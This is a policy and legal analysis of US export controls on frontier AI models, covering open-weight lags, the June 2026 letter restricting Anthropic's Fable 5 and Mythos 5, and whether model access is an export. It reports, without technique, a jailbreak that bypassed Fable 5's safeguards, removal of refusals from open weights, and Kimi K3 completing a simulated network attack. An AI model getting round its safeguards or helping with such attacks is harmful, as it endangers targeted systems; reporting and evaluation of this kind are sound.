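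In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and compares it with American models from four and six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which looked only at cyber tasks, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's estimate that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

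| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, CAISI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice, reported by CAISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months, from the release dates |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months, from the release dates |
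| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |

Based on these figures, a typical closed model would have stayed under control for about four to eight months after its release if BIS had enforced the rule. This is an inference, since nobody ever applied Note 2. GPT-5, if it was above the threshold at all, would have left the control around April 2026, and GPT-5.2 around June. Licences usually last four years, so they would have remained valid long after they were needed.

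The period could have been shorter, because Note 2 called for "widely used" benchmarks. Officials who took that phrase literally would have had to exclude tests like PortBench, which would have moved the lag towards DeepSeek's two months. Delays in official opinions or inefficient training by the closed model's developer would have lengthened the period. The control would also have applied before release, starting when the weights were finished, which is when a lab might first want to copy them to a server abroad.

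The lag may have shrunk since then. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind". Kimi K3's coding results fit that estimate better than its cyber results do.

BIS intended something like this, since it expected models to spread in stages. Some models would always have been controlled, but the set would have changed every few months. A Chinese lab could have ended the US licence requirement for an American model by publishing a better one, so the US government would not have decided when each model left the set.

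### The dispute over exempting open weights

The case for leaving open weights alone goes back to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. The report appeared six months before the diffusion rule, and BIS cited it. NTIA could restrict open weights, monitor them and prepare to act, or simply promote openness. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, which contains the report's conclusions, advises against restrictions at that stage, and an accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) calls for active monitoring instead.

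NTIA argued that open weights let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals adapt powerful models that they could never afford to train. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that the evidence did not allow anyone to extrapolate the models' capabilities. NTIA thought that even with perfect forecasts, it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do without it. It therefore recommended gathering evidence before restricting anything.

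BIS made the same judgement in the diffusion rule and added examples. Small firms had used open weights to build many of the best translation tools, and independent researchers could study the risks of models they could download. Closed weights help only the developer, its direct partners and anyone who steals them. BIS concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now".

Critics can point out that the exemption removes state control over the models that spread furthest. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, in mid-2026. Developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, were based on them. Singapore's national language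 model and a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates also build on Qwen. Users of these models need no American licence, and the US government cannot switch the models off.

A developer's safeguards also become unreliable once the weights are public. In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but in a series of practical exercises it never refused to develop an attack. Users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals entirely.

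Defenders of the exemption reply that a licence requirement would not have changed this. BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over Chinese weights trained on chips made with American technology, but it has little power over a Beijing lab that ignores it, and none over people who copy the files once they are online. The requirement would have bound American developers and left more of the market to Chinese ones. Open models also help protect against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, The Decoder reports.

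This reply works for models that are already public and for labs abroad, but it does not explain why an American lab should be free to publish a new frontier model. Under the rule, a lab with a closed model above the threshold needed a licence to send the weights to one bank in Morocco, but it could publish them for anyone to download, including the bank, without one. Companies like Anthropic, which sell access to their models and depend on keeping the weights closed, have no wish to give them away, and this is the usual answer to the objection. It offers no assurance about a company that earns its money elsewhere and can afford to give its models away.

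The two sides also disagree about how much danger open models add. In 2025 BIS could argue that open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That was still true of Kimi K3 in 2026, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. The British and American evaluators had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

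Kimi K3 also shows how little monitoring can do by itself. Moonshot opened access to the model on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in between. It described what the model could do in an attack and found that its safeguards had not prevented it from helping with attacks. Neither government had the power to delay the release, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot then published the weights. NTIA's plan was to watch for evidence of heightened risk and then act. But nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are public, so such action can apply only to later models.

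## The June 2026 order to Anthropic: a licence requirement imposed by letter

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models by sending the company an is-informed letter, rather than using the unenforced 2025 diffusion rule. The letter imposed a licence requirement that took effect at once and extended to people who only used the models over the internet. His department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

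### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added this section because ECRA requires controls on Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services. Its first paragraph requires a licence to export an item only if the exporter knows that it is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries, including Iran and Cuba.

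Under the second paragraph, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching such users. The company then needs a licence for those exports, whatever it knows or believes about its customers. BIS can publish this notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or give it "individually by specific notice", which in practice means a letter. It doesn't have to invite public comment on a letter because a letter doesn't change the regulations. BIS published this provision in 2021 and uses it each time it sends a company such a letter.

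A control-list entry describes an item by its technical characteristics and binds everyone who holds such an item. ECCN 4E091 applied to any closed model above the threshold, including models not yet trained, and any company could read it in advance. A letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with an equally capable model has no new duty and may not know the letter exists. BIS can change or cancel the requirement by sending another letter.

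Most of these letters have been narrow. They usually concern dealings with particular customers, as Just Security explains, and often come before a public restriction on the same parties. In April 2025 BIS used one to require a licence only for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing to investors was the only public record of the requirement, according to the National Law Review. Sales resumed that July, again without a public document.

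### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it offered that version only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch.

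Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the White House on Thursday, and that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. By Friday morning senior officials were meeting about the matter.

At around noon on Friday, officials asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls he argued that the bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model's full abilities. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and believed they had proof. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, without success.

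Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., roughly four hours after Amodei joined the first call. It required an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included releasing a model to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company was to apply through BIS's ordinary online system, and that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

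Besides section 744.22, Lutnick cited an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports an export-control expert's view that the department had never used the ECRA provision before. Lutnick cited the risk that the models would be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but gave no supporting facts. The Harvard Law Review adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

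The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. That evening it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Such data might allow it to comply with a similar order without shutting out its American users.

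Security teams lost a tool that many of them wanted for defence. According to Dawn, more than 80 security specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. A legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued the government, The Next Web (2026) reports. American agencies, including the Pentagon, were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to US officials and company executives cited by The Irish Times.

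### How the requirement ended

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington, and the two sides talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports.

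The first letter had concerned foreigners, but the second produced a list of approved domestic customers. An American company is not a foreign person, so Anthropic had never needed a licence to serve one whose users were all American citizens or permanent residents. Almost any large company employs foreigners, however, and Anthropic could not tell which users they were.

The second letter also left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. So for four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the public version built on the same model.

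On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. An older model would answer the requests it blocked.

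In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases", but did not define that commitment. Anthropic has published more specific promises. It will give government evaluators early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also notify officials of serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help to develop a voluntary industry standard. None of these promises obliges Anthropic to wait for approval. It is not known whether the "protocols" do, because neither side has described them publicly.

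Sources disagree about how much of the restriction survived. Lutnick's announcement covered both models, and Anthropic said on its website on 1 July that it had restored access to them. But S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the department had only partially reversed the restriction, and the National Law Review reported that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

Anthropic's post of 30 June helps to reconcile these accounts. The company said that Mythos 5 was back for "a set of US organizations" and that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply a foreign partner, but it was consulting officials first. This fell short of state permission, because Anthropic could have gone ahead without breaking a licence requirement. However, the department had just shown how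 quickly it could impose one by letter.

### The official defence

Officials said Anthropic's conduct had forced them to issue the order. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said Amodei had rejected requests to either fix the weakness or halt the model, according to Digital Today. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the initial call and never refused to fix anything.

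The officials also gave different reasons for the restriction, and each implied a different way to end it. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

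A ban on foreign users makes most sense as a response to the suspected Chinese access. It is a poor response to a jailbreak, because American criminals could use the same technique and the letter did not restrict them. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected in The Irish Times that export controls kept the model from allied governments when they were supposed to be using it for cyber defence.

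Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported intervention, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

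That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure prompted the order. The two positions could still be compatible, because strong safeguards can have a weakness, and officials might consider even a small one unacceptable in a model built on Mythos.

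Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help to review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter, so Commerce can impose a restriction alone. Kessler's reasoning applies more clearly to section 744.22 than to the other power Lutnick cited, interim controls on an emerging technology, because critics in Congress argued that those controls have their own consultation procedure.

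### Objections in Congress and at Anthropic

Four members of the House, two from each party, had put that argument to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, published as Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and his colleagues asked:

- what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and who had evaluated it;
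- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had held them to the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to respond;
- what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would decide.

They wanted answers by 26 June. According to Duncan (2026), the government had not yet given an official explanation when they wrote. A published rule would have answered several of these questions in advance. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates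 to more national security".

Anthropic objected mainly to the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

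Reports agree that Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline but differ on when and for what. The Irish Times and HSF Kramer describe it as the time allowed for complying with the order, while a source in Fox Business says it was set in the first phone call, for taking Fable down. In either case, the company had an afternoon at most between the first call and a binding order, so the White House's account of "hours" of begging and Anthropic's complaint of short notice can both be true.

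Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could find the same software flaws that Fable found in Amazon's tests. If that is right, cutting off Fable did little to keep this ability from anyone, but the evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard a similar argument on 12 June and rejected it, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

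### Was it leverage?

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for earlier disputes. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. In a post on X, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the June order to that quarrel. OpenAI's comparable models stayed available, and a press report on 13 June said the White House had no plans to extend the controls to other companies.

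The administration denied any connection. Its conduct partly supports the denial, because it lifted the controls after Anthropic changed the safeguards, and no published term required the company to give way on surveillance or weapons. Agencies that wanted to damage Anthropic would also have had reason to stop using its models. But officials obtained commitments on future testing and releases that they had not been able to require by law, so the order gave them leverage whether or not they intended it to.

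Kessler was open about this use of the power. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward if cooperation was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they avoid the process in the June executive order.

### The American off switch

The order came just before the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June in Evian, France, where Amodei joined the leaders for lunch. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies that build on their products would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review. He urged Washington not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, Newsday reports. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced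 American models, according to Euronext.

The European Union was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals, when citizens of its member states lost access along with everyone else (Euronews, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council said the suspension had made the "kill switch" real. It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Adobe's suspension followed from sanctions on a hostile government, whereas the letter of 12 June made no exception for allies.

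The order also conflicted with President Trump's July 2025 programme to sell packages of American chips, models and software to partner countries, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign government that buys such a package wants assurance that the models will still work next year. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that buyers who cannot depend on American technology switch to inferior substitutes and help to develop them. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. He also considers lax controls dangerous, because widely sold technology eventually reaches China and Russia.

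### The five questions

While the order was in force, Anthropic needed a licence from the state and faced criminal penalties if it went ahead without one. The order covered far fewer models than the diffusion rule at full strength, but many more acts.

| Question | 2025 diffusion rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which object? | Closed weights above a compute threshold | Two named models |
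| Which act? | Sending weights abroad or revealing them to a foreign person | Export, transfer or release of the models, which the parties took to include API access |
| Who must ask? | Any holder of such weights, American or foreign | Anthropic |
| What is the default answer? | Denial for recipients based outside the listed countries; a licence exception for most others | Denial for every recipient |
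| What enforcement? | Criminal and civil penalties under a published rule | The same kinds of penalty under an unpublished letter |

Section 744.22 itself sets a presumption of denial for licence applications made because of such a letter. BIS wrote that policy for goods that might reach hostile military intelligence, but here it would have applied equally to a hospital in Germany. The department then eased the requirement through exemptions, which left little opportunity to apply the presumption.

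The order was also new in treating a model itself as the controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that Commerce had not done this before and that the diffusion rule had controlled weights. It is disputed whether the law allows this, or allows BIS to treat access as an export.

Four examples illustrate the letter's scope. In each, a user sends prompts to Fable 5 while the weights stay on an American server.

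The diffusion rule imposed no new restriction on a British bank clerk in London, but under the letter Anthropic needed a licence to serve her, even though Britain was among the 18 partners.

The diffusion rule would have let an Indian engineer on Anthropic's permanent staff in California inspect the model weights, because his employer is American. Under the letter, he needed a licence even to use the finished model.

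An American citizen working in Berlin is not a foreign person, but the letter also covered exports to any destination. If giving her access counts as exporting the model to Germany, her citizenship does not exempt that access from the licence requirement.

The EAR do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order did not limit the models to US citizens, although some reports said it did. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving a French citizen with permanent residence in Ohio, but he lost access on 12 June because Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish him from a French tourist.

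## Is giving access to a model an export? The legal argument

Lutnick's letter named two legal powers but did not explain how either of them covered a customer who types questions into a website. Commerce withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it. To defend it, government lawyers would have had to establish four points:

1. A model, or its weights, is technology or software covered by the EAR.
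2. Letting a foreign person query a model is an export or a release.
3. The powers Lutnick cited support an order that covers the whole world.
4. Nothing in the Constitution forbids such an order.

An order that cut off foreign subscribers needed all four claims, while one that only kept foreign engineers away from the weights did not need the claim about queries.

### Is a model "technology"?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, gives BIS jurisdiction over nearly every item in the United States and every item of American origin abroad. An item without its own entry on the control list is still covered, under the label EAR99. Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS demand a licence for any covered item, listed or not. So Commerce did not need a control-list entry for Fable, but Fable did have to be an item in the legal sense,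 meaning a commodity, software or technology.

Weights fit ECRA's definition of technology fairly easily. The definition covers information "necessary" for the development, production or use of something else, and a model cannot run without its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. BIS had classified them as technology in ECCN 4E091.

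Lutnick's letter, however, restricted "the Mythos or Fable models" without mentioning weights. In the EAR, technology usually means the know-how for making or using a product, such as the drawings for a drone. The drone itself is a commodity, and a finished model looks more like the drone than the drawings. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out on Mondaq that Lutnick never identified the items for which the two models were supposed to be necessary. The regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word can't have been written with chatbots in mind.

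The government could reply that a working model is software, which the EAR also cover. This answers the objection but makes it harder to control foreign employees' access to the weights. Section 734.13, on deemed exports, covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code. Programmers write and read source code, while object code is run by computers and is nearly unreadable to people. Model weights are similarly unreadable. If the weights are object code, Anthropic could give the complete file to a foreign engineer in California without a licence. To require a licence, Commerce would need the weights to count as technology.

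Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt because it was published. Section 734.7 excludes technology and software from the EAR once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, public websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy. The Harvard Law Review essay presents this as a plausible argument for Anthropic, which had described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

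The exemption is a poor fit, though. Subscribers could buy Fable's answers but could not obtain the model or pass it on, and Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners. Claiming the exemption would also have undercut Anthropic's better argument, that its users never receive the model, because the company could not easily maintain that it had also published the model to them.

The exemption covers open weights, which a lab has posted for anyone to download. BIS has withdrawn it for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, but the April 2026 text of the section has no such exception for weights. Once posted, open weights therefore fall outside the EAR, and BIS cannot use an is-informed letter under section 744.22 to bring them back.

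### What does a query send abroad?

A query is an export only if Anthropic sends an item out of the country or makes a deemed export, which requires a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* limits a release to a "visual or other" inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of technology or source code.

Suppose a clerk in London asks Fable to summarise a contract. She gets a few paragraphs of text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server.

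The government's best textual argument starts from the words "or other inspection". A person can inspect a machine by testing it as well as by looking at it, and distillation can copy some of a model's abilities using only its answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If a model's abilities are what make it dangerous, then selling access gives buyers part of what makes it dangerous.

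Against this, the Harvard essay cites the explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in its 2016 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The clerk could in theory take part in a distillation campaign, but she has only asked about a contract. Even a successful distiller ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour. The risk of distillation might justify a licence requirement for accounts that send suspicious volumes of queries, but it does little to justify one for other users.

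The exclusion of object code supports the same conclusion. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. The Harvard essay argues that if the risk of reconstruction doesn't make handing over object code a release, the risk of distillation shouldn't make a chat session one. This argument works for a foreigner inside the United States. It is less helpful to the clerk in London, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software, so her case depends on the simpler fact that nobody has sent her any.

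### The cloud opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered remote access before, in three advisory opinions to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2009 opinion concerned firms that rent out computing capacity. BIS found that the service was outside the EAR and told the company that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. If a customer exported the results of a computation, the provider would ordinarily not be the exporter. DeButts (2014), in a lawyer's summary, concludes that a provider need not police its servers but remains responsible for what it actually knows.

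In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to deemed exports. According to Burns (2013), a cloud provider may therefore employ foreign IT staff without difficulty, because the provider isn't an exporter. But ExportLawBlog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic of the earlier opinion somewhat at odds with normal export law. The 2011 opinion would also be of limited use to Anthropic's foreign engineers, who work on their employer's technology rather than a customer's files.

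The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the situation closest to using a chatbot. A company asked about an online store whose customers used fully featured software on the store's servers instead of downloading it. The agency answered that this is not an export of software, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for foreign governments using encryption software, including some that they would have needed a licence to download.

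BIS wrote in that opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", which helps the government. If a model is technology and not software, the finding about software does not protect its provider. But BIS did not say what technology it meant. In 2009 it had given manuals, instructions and technical assistance as examples, and providers do send those to their customers. Reading the clause to mean that using the software might itself be an export would negate most of the opinion.

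Government lawyers could also argue that the opinions don't bind BIS in a case like Anthropic's. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. The facts do differ, since a company that rents out computing capacity often doesn't know what its customers run, whereas Anthropic supplies the program itself. Also, under section 734.3(d), nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Read literally, though, that sentence doesn't address the reverse case, in which BIS has told an industry that an activity is not covered.

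Industry has relied on that answer for 17 years, and BIS still had the opinions on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power, though a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. BIS's own push for the bill makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had the power, as WilmerHale reports in questioning the authority for the November 2026 rule on remote use of chips.

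Lutnick evidently regarded giving access to a model as exporting it. In the published passages of his 26 June letter, reported by Semafor, he permitted trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 by lifting the licence requirement for exports to them. This makes it hard to defend the earlier letter by reading it narrowly. That letter required a licence for exports, transfers and deemed exports of the models. If queries are none of these, the letter was valid but did not apply to subscribers, and Anthropic cut them off out of caution.

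### Could the answers be the export?

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding this problem by treating the model's answer as the export. The answer crosses the border even if the model stays on its server, and it can be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item that the EAR control. A working method for breaking into a particular computer system might qualify. No one would then have to show that the user had inspected the model, because Anthropic would plainly have sent her the information.

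This is the most convincing basis for controlling any part of what a chatbot does, but it would cover only a small part. Most answers concern subjects such as contracts, recipes or homework, and fall outside the EAR because they don't meet the definition of technology. Answers that repeat published material are also exempt. The control list has entries on intrusion software, but when BIS introduced them, it exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic said the reported bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Such work could fall within the exemption if it led to a report to the software's maker, though a method for exploiting the flaws might not.

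The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention outputs, which did not yet exist. The government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, on the grounds that if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop controlled answers, only closing the service will. Rozenshtein recognises that this defence depends on whether the safeguards worked, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. The defence also requires a large step from licensing the transfer of controlled information to licensing every conversation that might contain some.

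### Do the cited powers cover the whole world?

Section 744.22 allowed Commerce to act in an afternoon, but it covers only military-intelligence users from a few listed countries. It also lets BIS restrict "specific" exports, and an order covering every destination and every foreign person is hard to call specific.

The government can answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Dubai, and a user in Berlin could forward an answer to Moscow within seconds. Customs papers and shipping times offer some protection against the diversion of physical products, but an online service has neither, so a ban limited to the listed countries might achieve very little. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military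 intelligence, but they find no precedent for requiring a licence for everyone on that basis.

The risk of diversion is a good reason to worry about anonymous accounts, but the letter also covered foreigners the government knew well. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Commerce would have to explain how a partner government's testing body posed an unacceptable risk of passing the models to Russia or China.

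The other power Lutnick cited, ECRA's provision on interim controls (section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code), has no list of countries. One example it gives of such a control is informing a person that a licence is required, which fits the letter well. A control could hardly be called interim if the department had to complete a long rulemaking before imposing it.

However, the section applies to technology that a separate interagency process, with public notice and comment, has identified as emerging. In its letter, Liccardo's office asked on what basis Commerce could bypass this process. Since no interagency review had taken place, the government would have to argue that it may impose an interim control before identifying the technology as emerging, as well as before issuing a final rule. Officials could then skip the process whenever they wanted to act quickly.

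One of Commerce's powers therefore had a fast procedure but covered only a limited list of countries. The other applied worldwide, but Commerce had apparently skipped the procedure for using it. A more orderly option was 0Y521, a temporary series on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest publishing an entry there, with technical parameters that all developers could read.

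Commerce could have used section 744.6 to regulate the service without calling it an export. The section restricts what Americans may do to support certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, even when they send no controlled item. BIS had warned cloud companies in its 2009 opinion that the section's rules on weapons applied to their services. But the section requires a connection to those uses or users, so it would have supported an order about suspicious accounts but not one about a hospital in Germany.

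The Treasury has already barred some cloud services to Russia under a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so it could restrict access to a model without calling that access an export. But as the Harvard essay explains, the act's Berman Amendment prohibits controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. ECRA has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, so a company that objects to an export control on free-speech grounds has to rely on the Constitution.

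### The encryption cases

American courts last dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when the government licensed the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, which makes it speech under the First Amendment. The licence requirement was a prior restraint, because Bernstein needed official consent before he could speak. Courts allow such requirements only with clear standards, short deadlines and prompt judicial review, and the export rules lacked these safeguards.

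Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It also held that the government may regulate code for what it does, if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

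Neither case produced a final ruling against export controls. The California court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. The judges in *Junger* sent that case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington had already upheld the distinction between book and disk, but an appeals court later sent the case back without deciding it. Under the EAR today, encryption source code is still exempt in a printed book but covered on a disk.

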